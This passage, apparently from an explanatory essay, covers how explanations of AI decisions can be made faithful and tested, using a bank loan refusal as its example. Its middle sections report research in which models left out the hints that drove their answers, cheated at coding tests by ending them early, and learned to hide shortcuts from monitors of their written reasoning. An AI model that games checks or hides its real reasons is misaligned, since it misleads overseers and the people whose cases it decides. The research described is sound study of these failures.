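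The bank should also give people a way to find out more. The need for this was one of the main findings of the expert-systems period. Moore and Paris noted that people who ask for advice often don't understand the first explanation and ask follow-up questions. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, built a system that recorded the goal of each explanation and the assumptions it had made about the user, so that it could try again if the user was confused. In an example from Moore and Paris, a related program advises a programmer to replace one command with another because the new one works on any "generalized variable". The program defines the term because it has no record that this user knows it, and would leave the definition out for a user who did.

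*Explanation as a process* (2021) describes a system in which people start with a brief explanation of one result, ask for more detail in words or pictures, and can return to the previous explanation if they get lost. The system works with models made of logical rules, so the extra detail comes from those rules. With a black box, asking for more detail may only produce more approximations.

Some evidence suggests that giving details in stages is better than giving them all at once. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that people who could reveal a detailed explanation step by step took in much more than people given a summary, and found it about as easy. People who got the same details all at once did not consistently do better than those given a summary. Users preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable with them, so the bank should not assume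 a short letter is adequate because nobody complains about it.

For our applicant, the top layer could be letter C with a sentence about what else the bank considered. The next layer could contain the score, the limit, and the facts the bank used, so the applicant can look for mistakes. After that, the applicant or an adviser could ask the bank to run the application again with different facts. Leslie recommends a similar arrangement, with a basic explanation for everyone, more technical versions for anyone who wants them, a plain-language glossary, and staff to answer questions. Leslie allows reasonable limits on the detail to protect confidential information and stop people from gaming the system.

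Even when an explanation is layered, the first page must not mislead, because many people will read nothing else. Those with the least time or confidence are probably the least likely to ask for more. Any fact that would change what the applicant does next belongs on that first page. The staff who answer questions also need to be able to run the model or reach someone who can. Otherwise they can only repeat the letter or invent an answer.

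Sometimes no short version will pass the check. The effect of a higher income might depend on so many other facts that any brief statement about it would be wrong for a large share of applicants. The bank can then give each applicant only the results it has tested for their case, such as "With a salary of £28,000 we would have approved this loan", and admit that it can't offer a general rule. If even these results are too erratic to be useful, for example because the model approves the loan at £28,000 but refuses it at £29,000, better wording won't help, and the bank should reconsider whether to use the model for this decision.

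## Explanations that a language model gives of its own answers

All the methods described so far need someone to investigate the model and write up what they found. A chatbot seems to make this unnecessary, because anyone can ask it why it gave an answer, get an explanation in plain language within seconds, and ask as many follow-up questions as they like.

Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot, which recommends refusal. The officer asks why, and the reply is that the applicant has a recent default and a low income. This explanation reads much like letter C, but the bank could write letter C only because its engineers had run the loan model with different inputs. Nobody has done that with the chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It produced the explanation the same way it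 produced the recommendation, by generating likely text.

### Three texts that a user may see

The officer received a reason written after the answer. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, call this a self-explanation, meaning one that language models produce about their own output, "providing justification for their own behavior". The definition does not distinguish explanation from justification, and chatbots' replies often don't either.

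When a user asks a language model to explain its recommendation, the model continues a conversation that now includes that recommendation. The same parameters generate both texts from much the same input, so a factor that affected the recommendation may well appear in the explanation. But nothing in this procedure ensures that the explanation describes how the model produced the recommendation. If the model recommends refusing a loan, for example, its explanation could be a good guess at why a lender might refuse that applicant, and it would read exactly the same.

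A language model's explanation of its answer can differ from how it produced that answer, even in simple arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced the process by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which covered sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked for its method, the reply described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a valid method taught in schools but not all of what the model had done.

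The second kind of text is the reasoning a model writes *before* its answer, known as a *chain of thought*. *Reasoning models* are language models whose training encourages them to write a lot of it. Given a question x, the model first generates reasoning c, and then generates an answer from both x and c. This reasoning is much more strongly linked to the answer than a reason written afterwards, because the answer is partly based on it. But the answer also depends directly on x and on whatever the model computes without writing it down, so the model may reach its answer without the written reasoning making any difference. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), a plain-language account from a Canadian AI institute, compares reasoning traces to a tutor's worked solution, which shows a student how the problem could be solved but not necessarily how the tutor solved it.

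The third kind is a summary of the reasoning, made for display. According to *Gemini thinking*, a Google page for software developers, each step of reasoning from the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models comes with an encrypted representation of the model's internal state, and sometimes with a summary. A company that builds a product on these models therefore can't compare the summary with the original reasoning. The amount of reasoning behind a summary also varies, since Google Cloud lists it as a setting for the newer Gemini 4 models. A panel labelled "thinking" in another product might show either the reasoning or a summary of it, and anyone who relies on it should find out which.

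A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out an important detail. Suppose the reasoning about our applicant runs to 300 lines, and in one line the model remarks that the applicant's first name suggests a foreign nationality. A summary could easily drop that line as minor, and the officer would never learn of it. The final reply can also omit parts of the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output.

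### Adding a hint and looking for it in the explanation

Nobody can read a language model's reasons off a formula, as we could with the loan model. Researchers get around this by adding a factor themselves, so that they know it was there and can see whether it changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out a typical version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
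2. Ask again, with a line at the start such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is any option other than the model's first answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the explanation in those cases mentions the hint.

Suppose researchers ask 400 questions, the hint changes 80 answers, and the explanations for 20 of those 80 answers mention the professor. The rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The other 320 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on their answers.

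Two things can distort this figure. Language models often give different answers when someone repeats the same question, so a few of the 80 would probably have changed to C without the hint, and their explanations correctly omitted it. The fourth step is also difficult to do accurately, because an explanation might mention the professor but argue for C on other grounds, and a search for the word "professor" would count it as a success.

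Miles Turpin and three colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2023. They put multiple-choice examples in the prompt and reordered the options so that the right answer was always in the same position, say B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for whichever wrong answer the model had picked. Turpin concluded in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that written reasoning doesn't provide transparency, because the process that produces the explanation is itself a black box.

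Those models came before reasoning models, and it seemed possible that training a model to reason at length would fix the problem. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning often didn't mention them. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In one case the researchers added "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem, and the model wrote out several steps, including some invented arithmetic, that ended at 4. An analysis of the model's internals indicated that the answer came from the hint and that the steps had little effect on it.

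Chua and Evans got a higher figure for the same DeepSeek model. Its reasoning mentioned their hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, so training in reasoning seems to help. *Lie to Me* notes that this comparison used only hints that appeal to somebody's opinion, on a single set of exam questions, which may account for the gap between 39% and 59%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that letting a model write more raised the rate to as much as 90% in some settings, though it mostly tested small and medium-sized models.

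The rate at which language models disclose their reasons ranges from 7% to 90%, depending on the model, the kind of hint, the task and the space available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both date from early 2025, so it would be a mistake to quote their rates of 25% and 39% for a chatbot in late 2026.

A bank can run the experiment on its own system by submitting an application twice, the second time with a different first name or a note that a colleague favours refusal. It should repeat each version several times to allow for random variation. If the recommendation changes with the name or the note but the explanation still mentions only the default and the income, the explanation is probably leaving out something that influenced the recommendation.

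### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model interpretable. For a chain of thought to be faithful, they say, each step must be sound reasoning, the steps must affect the answer, and the text must disclose all the relevant causes. To test whether a step affects the answer, they suggest replacing a statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant and doesn't belong in the explanation.

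Written reasoning often fails to meet these conditions even without a planted hint. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it is actually 13, and then use 13 a few lines later without comment. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. In other experiments, adding meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. So at least some of the benefit of a chain of thought may come from the extra computation, regardless of the words.

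Barez and colleagues think the main cause is that these models compute many things in parallel, while a text can present only one line of reasoning at a time. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the fact, recognise an entry in the eight times table and carry out the division, all at the same time. The written explanation would include at most one of these.

One example from Barez and colleagues is weaker than they suggest. A model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12. When researchers delete that step, the model still gives 12, and Barez and colleagues take this to show that it was not relying on the step. But they also say that when one route to an answer is blocked, another can take over. The model might therefore have relied on the step when it was there and used another route when it was gone. The deletion shows only that the step wasn't necessary. Similarly,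 an applicant with two problems, each serious enough for a refusal, would still be refused if we removed either one, but we wouldn't conclude that neither had counted.

The mistake they warn about is common. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the chains as a way of making models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues in reply that the hint experiment does not distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. A chain of thought compresses a lot of computation into a short text, so it must leave things out. Many explanations that did not mention a hint still passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. In the terms of the last section, these explanations were sound but incomplete.

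This is a fair point about what the experiment measures, but it doesn't help the applicant much. If the model recommended refusal because of the default, the income and the applicant's first name, an explanation that lists only the default and the income is sound, but it omits the only factor the applicant could complain about. How much an omission matters depends on what is left out, and the people who most need to know that can't see it.

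A second reply is that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't reach an answer without it. Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads, but they have to write down intermediate results for 4,837 × 962, and anyone can then read them. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, discusses a Google DeepMind paper which found that chains of thought are more faithful when a model needs them to complete the task.

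There is also evidence that reading a model's reasoning is useful. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on a model that cheated at programming tasks by ending the tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies, universities and the UK AI Security Institute, says that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour but describes it as a rare opportunity for safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this paper and the one by Barez and colleagues. The two positions are compatible, because a model's reasoning can provide valuable clues even if it doesn't reliably explain any particular answer.

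A safety team that reads thousands of chains of thought benefits if it can spot most of the bad ones, but a loan applicant needs the one about their own case to be right. Recommending refusal for someone with a recent default and a low income is probably closer to calculating 7 × 8 than 4,837 × 962, in that the model can most likely do it without writing anything down. The argument that a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer therefore offers little reassurance about everyday judgements of this sort. It works better when a loan officer asks the chatbot to add up repayments across 14 accounts, because the written figures are more likely to have affected the answer, and the officer can check them with a calculator.

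In future, models may need written reasoning for fewer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is among the tests in which models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better initial training are also better at reasoning they don't write down, and concluded that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models improve. Design changes can have the same effect. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

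Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that explanations may not need to be faithful. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases from its training, and then explain it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the textbook reasons to check the diagnosis. Wick and Thompson defended reconstructed explanations in expert systems in the same way, and the defence has the same limit, since the textbook reasons may hide a bias that affects the next patient.

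It seems best to treat a chatbot's stated reasons as suggestions about what to test. If the reply is that a higher income would have changed the recommendation, the officer can raise the income in the application, start a new conversation so that the earlier answer has no influence, and ask again a few times. If the recommendation changes, the officer has a counterfactual explanation that is true of the system.

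### A training penalty that reached the written reasoning

If a model's explanations leave out embarrassing factors, training it to give better ones may improve how the explanations look without changing the model's behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a measured case.

During training, a model receives a score for each attempt at a task, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Developers call this *reward hacking*. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2%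 to 36.4%.

As a rough illustration, if there were 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 would go unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would see a fall from about 89 to 80 and think things had improved slightly, while someone who searched for suspicious words would think they had improved enormously.

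In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer included in the scoring, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although one small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. OpenAI's 2025 research had a similar result. Naru News reports that when OpenAI's researchers penalised a model's reasoning for revealing cheating, the model cheated less often but didn't stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

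Both results concern programming shortcuts rather than explanations for the public, but a bank could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its compliance staff review the chatbot's explanations, reject any that mention an applicant's neighbourhood, and use their verdicts to train the next version. The easiest way for the system to avoid rejections is to stop mentioning neighbourhoods, even if its recommendations still depend on them. Customer ratings have a similar weakness, since customers can judge only whether an explanation seems good. When an explanation reveals an unacceptable reason, the bank should correct the decision-making rather than the explanation. It also needs a check that doesn't rely on the explanation, such as comparing recommendations for paired applications that differ only in neighbourhood.

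### Using a language model to reword another system's explanation

A language model can also help explain another system's decisions. The bank could keep its loan model, compute Shapley values for each refusal and have a language model turn them into a letter. This is safer than relying on a model's explanation of its own answers, because the bank can check the letter against the Shapley values.

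The letter will be easier to read than the numbers. Our applicant's attribution is "D: +0.425, L: +0.325, reference: 0.10", which most people would not understand. A language model can put this into ordinary sentences, translate them into the applicant's first language, and define any word they ask about. It can also explain many different combinations of reasons. A bank that wanted a separate paragraph for every set of one to four reasons from a list of 20 would have to write 6,195 of them.

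Rewording an explanation can't make it more faithful, and it can introduce errors. The letter below is the kind a language model might write from our applicant's Shapley values. We check it first against those values and then against the loan model.

| Sentence in the letter | Against the Shapley values | Against the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| "We refused your application mainly because you recently defaulted on a debt." | Agrees, since the default has the larger value | Misleading, since the default alone would not have led to refusal |
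| "Your low income also raised your risk score." | Agrees | True |
| "People on low incomes often struggle when their bills go up." | No support | No support |
| "With a higher income you would have scored about 52, which is still over our limit of 50." | Agrees, since 85 − 32.5 = 52.5 | False, since the score would have been 40 |

The third sentence gives an invented reason. It may be true of people in general, but the attribution does not show that this is why income counts in the model. Such additions are hard to avoid, because language models are trained on many sensible remarks about debt and these remarks make a letter flow well. The addition turns part of the explanation into a justification that nobody at the bank has approved.

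The fourth sentence does the most harm. Readers of letter A would be misled only if they did the subtraction themselves, but this letter gives them the result, and an applicant has no reason to doubt a figure from the bank. Someone who checked the letter only against the Shapley values would accept this sentence. Measuring the accuracy of a reworded explanation therefore requires comparing it with both the attribution and the model.

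A checker splits each letter into claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The checker also needs a list of facts that every letter must contain, because a letter can leave out something essential even if all its claims are supported. This letter, for example, never mentions that the values compare the applicant with someone who has neither problem. Since the same numbers can produce a different letter each time, the bank should generate several letters from each set of numbers and report how often errors occur.

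Another language model could do much of this marking, but it might well accept the same faulty subtraction. People should mark a sample of letters independently and see how often they disagree with the language model's marks. Any claim about what would have changed the decision should be tested by running the loan model with that change. Finding out whether the letter is clear takes a separate test with readers.

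A better approach is to prevent the errors by giving the language model different material. If the bank supplies the results of changes it has already tested ("higher income: score 40, approve"), the language model doesn't need to do the subtraction. The bank can also write the sentences about the decision and its counterfactuals itself, and leave only the surrounding text to the language model. Follow-up questions are the hardest to control. If an applicant asks what would have happened with another £2,000 a year, the language model needs to be able to run the loan model on that figure. Otherwise its reply will be a guess, written as confidently as the rest of the letter.

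## Criteria and measures for the quality of an explanation

Several letters about the same refusal can all be true, so the bank needs some way to decide which is best. Decades of psychological research on which explanations people prefer suggests that the bank should consider people's preferences but not choose a letter on that basis alone.

### What people want from an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller criticizes AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay person.

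Explanations are *contrastive*, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't name the alternative. In Miller's example, someone who asks why a program labelled a picture a fly rather than a beetle learns nothing from hearing that it has six legs, because beetles have six legs too. Our applicant might be comparing the refusal with the approval they expected, or with a friend's loan. The main reason for the refusal can change with the comparison, just as Shapley values can change with the choice of reference applicant.

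Explanations are *selected*. People expect an explanation to give only one or two of many causes, and they tend to choose unusual ones. They say that the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, not because there was oxygen in the atmosphere, though the explosion needed both. Miller also describes Chockler and Halpern's formula for how responsible a cause is for a result, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before removing the cause would change the result. For our applicant, removing either the default or the low income reverses the refusal without any other change, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. A letter that mentions only the default therefore leaves out an equally responsible cause. If each problem had been enough for a refusal by itself, each would have a responsibility of ½.

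People care more about causes than probabilities. Miller imagines a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam. "Most students got about 50%" won't satisfy them. Explaining why most students did badly would be better, and explaining why this student did would be better still. A bank's model contains only statistical patterns, which don't show why people on low incomes default more often. The bank can still give the facts that led to the refusal, but any reason it gave for why such people fail to repay would be invented, like the one in the language model's letter.

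Finally, explanations are *social*. In one experiment, people had to explain why a boy called George had assaulted someone at school. They changed their explanation depending on whether the listener already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight. In conversation, a loan officer can also adapt an explanation to what the applicant already knows, which isn't possible in a standard letter.

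### When people prefer the wrong explanation

An explanation can be contrastive, brief and suited to its reader without being less true. Miller also describes riskier preferences. People favour explanations that are simple, cover many facts and agree with what they already believe.

For example, experimenters told people about Cheryl, who had gained weight and was tired and nauseous. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, had glandular fever and had a stomach virus. This preference may be sensible, since three separate causes are unlikely to coincide. But Lombrozo ran a similar experiment in which participants learned how common each illness was, and the combination of several causes was more probable than the single one. Many still chose the single cause, though the preference was weaker, and it took a large difference in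 probability to change their minds.

Extra detail can also make a less probable explanation seem more probable. People rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a more likely reason for Fred going to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry", although the first can't be true unless the second is.

Miller concludes that if the goal is to create trust, designers should consider simplicity, generality and coherence "beside or even above likelihood". This is reasonable advice for getting people to accept an explanation, but a bank that followed it might send letter B, which mentions only the default. That letter is simpler than letter C and fits what most people already believe, that banks dislike defaults.

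*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) defends a more moderate version of this position. It argues that an explanation people can read probably can't be completely faithful, and should instead be *coherent*, meaning that the person finds no contradiction in it. Faithfulness is useful because it helps with coherence, but it isn't necessary. A contradiction doesn't mean the explanation has failed, because the exchange can continue. This might work for someone who uses a system every day, but a refused applicant is unlikely to find the contradiction that would expose a false reason.

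It seems best to use Miller's findings to choose among explanations that the bank has already checked against the model. The findings can help the bank decide which true reason to put first, but not whether a reason is true.

### Three lists of criteria

Most lists of criteria treat an explanation's truth separately from how well it communicates. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these two qualities *causal validity* and *meaningfulness*. A list of every factor behind a loan decision could be valid but meaningless to the applicant.

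Mittelstadt also distinguishes the explanation as a product from the process of giving it. The product should be contrastive, selective, sparse and truthful. It should also mention abnormal facts that influenced the result and tell the person something they didn't already know. The process should be interactive, relevant to the person's question and suited to their level of expertise. A provider can meet these criteria and still deceive the person by picking a true reason that hides a discriminatory one, and Mittelstadt says this kind of deception urgently needs solutions.

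Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out NIST's version:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies some evidence or reasons for its output or process. They needn't be correct or intelligible.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipient understands them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

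A system could meet NIST's first two principles with a clear but false explanation, so the third principle, explanation accuracy, is needed as well. The accuracy of an explanation is different from the accuracy of the decision it explains.

The knowledge-limits principle, which the other lists mostly neglect, is that a system should say when it cannot give a reliable answer. A program that identifies birds should say it cannot identify a species if someone gives it a picture of an apple or a photograph that is too blurred. A bank that built its model from the records of salaried employees should not present a decision about a self-employed musician with its usual confidence. Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on how to measure whether systems follow this principle.

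*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) has the longest list, with twelve properties. Six concern content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (whether the explanation uses concepts that people understand). Three concern presentation: compactness, composition and confidence. The last three concern the user: context, coherence and controllability.

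The same word can mean different things in different lists. Nauta and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations. In Lago and colleagues' framework for medical devices, it means that *similar* inputs get similar explanations, which Nauta and colleagues call continuity and Mittelstadt calls stability. Mittelstadt uses "consistency" when comparing explanations across different models trained on the same data. A supplier who promises the bank "consistent explanations" could mean any of these.

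For someone judging an explanation of a single decision, the lists reduce to about eight criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Measure | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Did these factors drive the output? | Change them and run the model again | A believable reason that the model didn't use |
| Completeness | Did anything else matter? | Change the inputs that the explanation omits | One true reason hides another |
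| Stability | Would a nearly identical applicant get a similar explanation? | Alter the application slightly and compare | The main reason changes when income rises by £1 |
| Contrast | Why this result and not the expected one? | Ask readers what would have changed it | A list of factors with no hint of what would have helped |
| Comprehensibility | Can this reader follow it? | Ask readers to restate and use it | Correct numbers that readers misuse |
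| Relevance | Does it answer the person's question? | Compare it with the questions people ask | A general account sent to someone looking for a mistake |
| Stated limits | Is the model reliable for this case? | Submit cases it was not built for | The same confident letter for everyone |
| Room to respond | Can the person ask more or correct a fact? | Check the answers to follow-up questions | A reply that repeats the letter |

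The table omits coherence with people's existing beliefs, or plausibility, because an explanation can look unreasonable for two reasons. The explanation method may have made a mistake, or it may have correctly revealed a mistake in the model. The bank should investigate either way, but it shouldn't mark the explanation down for being surprising. Scoring coherence has that effect, yet Nauta and colleagues found that it was one of the two properties researchers measured most often, and that researchers who measured only one property in a paper often chose it.

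### Testing with experts, lay people or nobody

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted methods of evaluating explanations into three levels, which most later work has adopted. In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts use the explanation for a real task, such as reading radiology scans. In *human-grounded* evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. In *functionally-grounded* evaluation, researchers work without human participants and compute a stand-in for quality, such as the length of the explanation or how much the model's output changes when they remove the inputs the explanation names.

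The computed measures take few resources and let researchers compare thousands of variations, more than any group of volunteers could read. They also avoid the bias of human judges, who tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations and so may penalise a method that describes the model more faithfully. But a short explanation isn't necessarily clear, and Nauta and colleagues report that Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed measures worked best once user studies had shown that people could understand that type of model.

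These levels do not quite fit a loan refusal. Experts are at the top because researchers had professional users in mind, but it is the applicant who uses a refusal letter. The most realistic test would therefore involve people the bank has refused, however little they know about lending. The bank would learn very little from testing the letter on credit analysts.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

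*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that researchers mostly use computational measures to evaluate explanations and make too little use of human evaluation. *Position* (2026), which has the most recent count, used a language model to survey the literature and found that only 11% of the papers included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

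Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences. They found that 22% of the papers included a user study, and about a quarter of those studies, or roughly 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing as evidence.

The lowest estimate of how many explainable AI papers test their explanations with people comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched 18,254 papers for mentions of such tests, read the 253 that matched, and found that 128 had tested with people, or 0.7% of the total. This figure is almost certainly too low, because they searched only titles and abstracts, and looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment"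 but not the common term "user study". Suh and colleagues say that even if they had missed nine out of ten papers that tested with people, the true figure would be only 7%.

The counts cover different sets of papers, so the fall from 22% to 11% doesn't show that researchers have become less careful. All the counts suggest that a bank can't assume anyone has tried a method on ordinary people just because its inventors call it explainable.

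Even when researchers involve people, the tests are often weak. Suh and colleagues found that in many of the 128 papers, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought the system was explainable, yes or no. In others, they compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part.

### What each measure can show

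In the strongest tests, people have to use an explanation. In *forward simulation*, they see new cases and predict what the system will do. Baer and colleagues, for instance, gave each participant 20 practice cases with feedback on the AI's actual answer, then 20 test cases without feedback. A high score suggests that people have learned something they can apply beyond the original case, but scores can be misleading if the cases are unbalanced.

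Our loan model approves three of its four possible cases, so someone who has read no explanation and always answers "approve" will score 75%. Someone who has read that the bank refuses people with a recent default will also score 75%, because they will be wrong only about defaulters with ordinary incomes. If the test shows the refused case three times, so that half the correct answers are "refuse", the guesser's score drops to 50% and the reader's rises to 83%. But the reader still wrongly believes that the bank refuses everyone with a recent default, so the bank should look at which cases people get wrong as well as their total scores.

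People may also predict what they think is right instead of what the model will do. Phillips and colleagues describe a study of house prices that dealt with this by asking participants for both. Including a group that receives no explanation also helps, because it shows how well people can predict the model using common sense alone.

Forward simulation suits a loan officer who sees many applications. A more useful test for an applicant is whether they can *predict the effect of a change*. The applicant sees one case and its result, then says what would have happened if some fact had been different. This is close to what they will have to work out when deciding whether to apply again. However, the test covers only the changes that someone thought to ask about, and a person can get the answer right for the wrong reason.

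Asking people to *state the rule in their own words* can reveal such wrong reasons. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. The answers are harder to mark, and people who write fluently have an advantage. Someone can also copy a sentence from the letter without understanding it, so it is better to ask how they would explain the refusal to a friend.

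*Satisfaction* is much easier to measure. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a common instrument by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, people rate how much they agree with statements about an explanation. Their ratings can show that a letter feels confusing or incomplete, which matters because people may stop reading a letter that annoys them. The scale doesn't measure whether they have understood the system or whether the explanation is true. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) warn in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness.

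Using a published scale doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) mentions a set of nine satisfaction questions that were checked by their content validity ratio. A panel of judges says whether each question is essential, and the ratio is (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2), where n is the number who say yes and N is the size of the panel. If 9 out of 12 judges say yes, the ratio is (9 − 6) ÷ 6 = 0.5. The ratio measures how far the judges agree that a question belongs in the questionnaire, not whether people would give the same answers next week or whether those with higher scores understand more. It seems safer to treat such a scale as a sensible questionnaire than as a psychometrically validated test. *Beyond Satisfaction* also cites a review by Lopes and colleagues, which found that satisfaction is more informative when it comes from experts, because lay people's satisfaction may not reflect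 the quality of an explanation.

The most realistic measure is the *action people take*. The bank could record how many refused applicants correct a mistake in their file, ask for a review, or later reapply and succeed. But people's actions depend on more than the explanation. An applicant who understands that a higher income would help may be unable to find a better job. A fall in complaints might mean that the letter is clear, or that readers have concluded there is no point in complaining. To isolate the letter's effect, the bank would have to randomly assign each applicant one of two truthful versions and wait months for the results.

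### A small test of the refusal letter

Suppose the bank wants to test letter C before using it, with a sentence added about the applicant's address:

"We refused your application because you have both a recent default and a low income. If either had been different, and everything else had stayed the same, we would have approved it. Your address made no difference."

It recruits 60 adults with no training in machine learning or lending, including some who find official letters hard to read. Half, chosen at random, get this letter, and the rest get one that says only "We refused your application because your risk score was too high." Everyone imagines being the applicant and keeps the letter in front of them. They can answer each question with "approve", "refuse" or "the letter doesn't tell me".

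| What would the bank have done, or do, if… | Correct answer | What a mistake would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| your income had not been low? | Approve | The reader thinks the default alone was enough |
| you had not recently defaulted? | Approve | The reader thinks the low income alone was enough |
| you had lived at a different address? | Refuse | The reader suspects a factor that didn't count |
| you applied again tomorrow with nothing changed? | Refuse | The reader thinks the result was a matter of luck, or isn't paying attention |
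| you earned £500 a year more? | The letter doesn't tell me | The reader is guessing what "low" means |
| you applied next year, when the default is no longer recent? | The letter doesn't tell me | The reader takes the letter as a promise |

Each answer is correct for two of the six questions, so someone who always gives the same answer scores two. An engineer must find the correct answers to the first four questions by running the model rather than reading the letter, because otherwise a clear but false letter would pass. Running the model for the question about the address would also expose a hidden neighbourhood rule before any reader saw the letter.

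Participants then explain the refusal to an imaginary friend in a sentence or two. Two markers score these explanations without knowing which letter each participant read. They give one point for the default, one for the low income and one for saying that both were needed for the refusal, and they note any reason that isn't in the letter. In the last two questions, participants say what they would do next and how satisfied they are with the letter. The bank uses these answers to improve the wording, but a high satisfaction score doesn't make up for failing the rest of the test.

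The bank should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results. It might reject the letter if any of these things happens:

- Fewer than 24 of its 30 readers correctly answer *both* the question about income and the question about the default.
- More than three readers make the same costly mistake, such as expecting a refusal even with a higher income.
- More than three readers give their friend a reason that isn't in the letter.
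- Its readers do no better on the first two questions than people who got the letter without reasons.

These limits are a matter of judgement, and a bank might reasonably set stricter ones for a mortgage than for a store card. Letter B would fail the first rule because its readers would get the question about income wrong.

A test with 30 readers in each group can reveal that a letter is bad but can't prove that it is good. If 24 of the 30 succeed, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. If nobody makes a particular mistake, up to about one in ten of all applicants might still make it. The comparison between letters is even less certain. If 24 readers succeed with the full letter and 18 with the other, the difference is 20 points with a margin of error of about 23, so it could be due to chance. With 100 people in each group and the same percentages, the margin would be about 12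 points, and the bank could be fairly confident that the reasons had helped.

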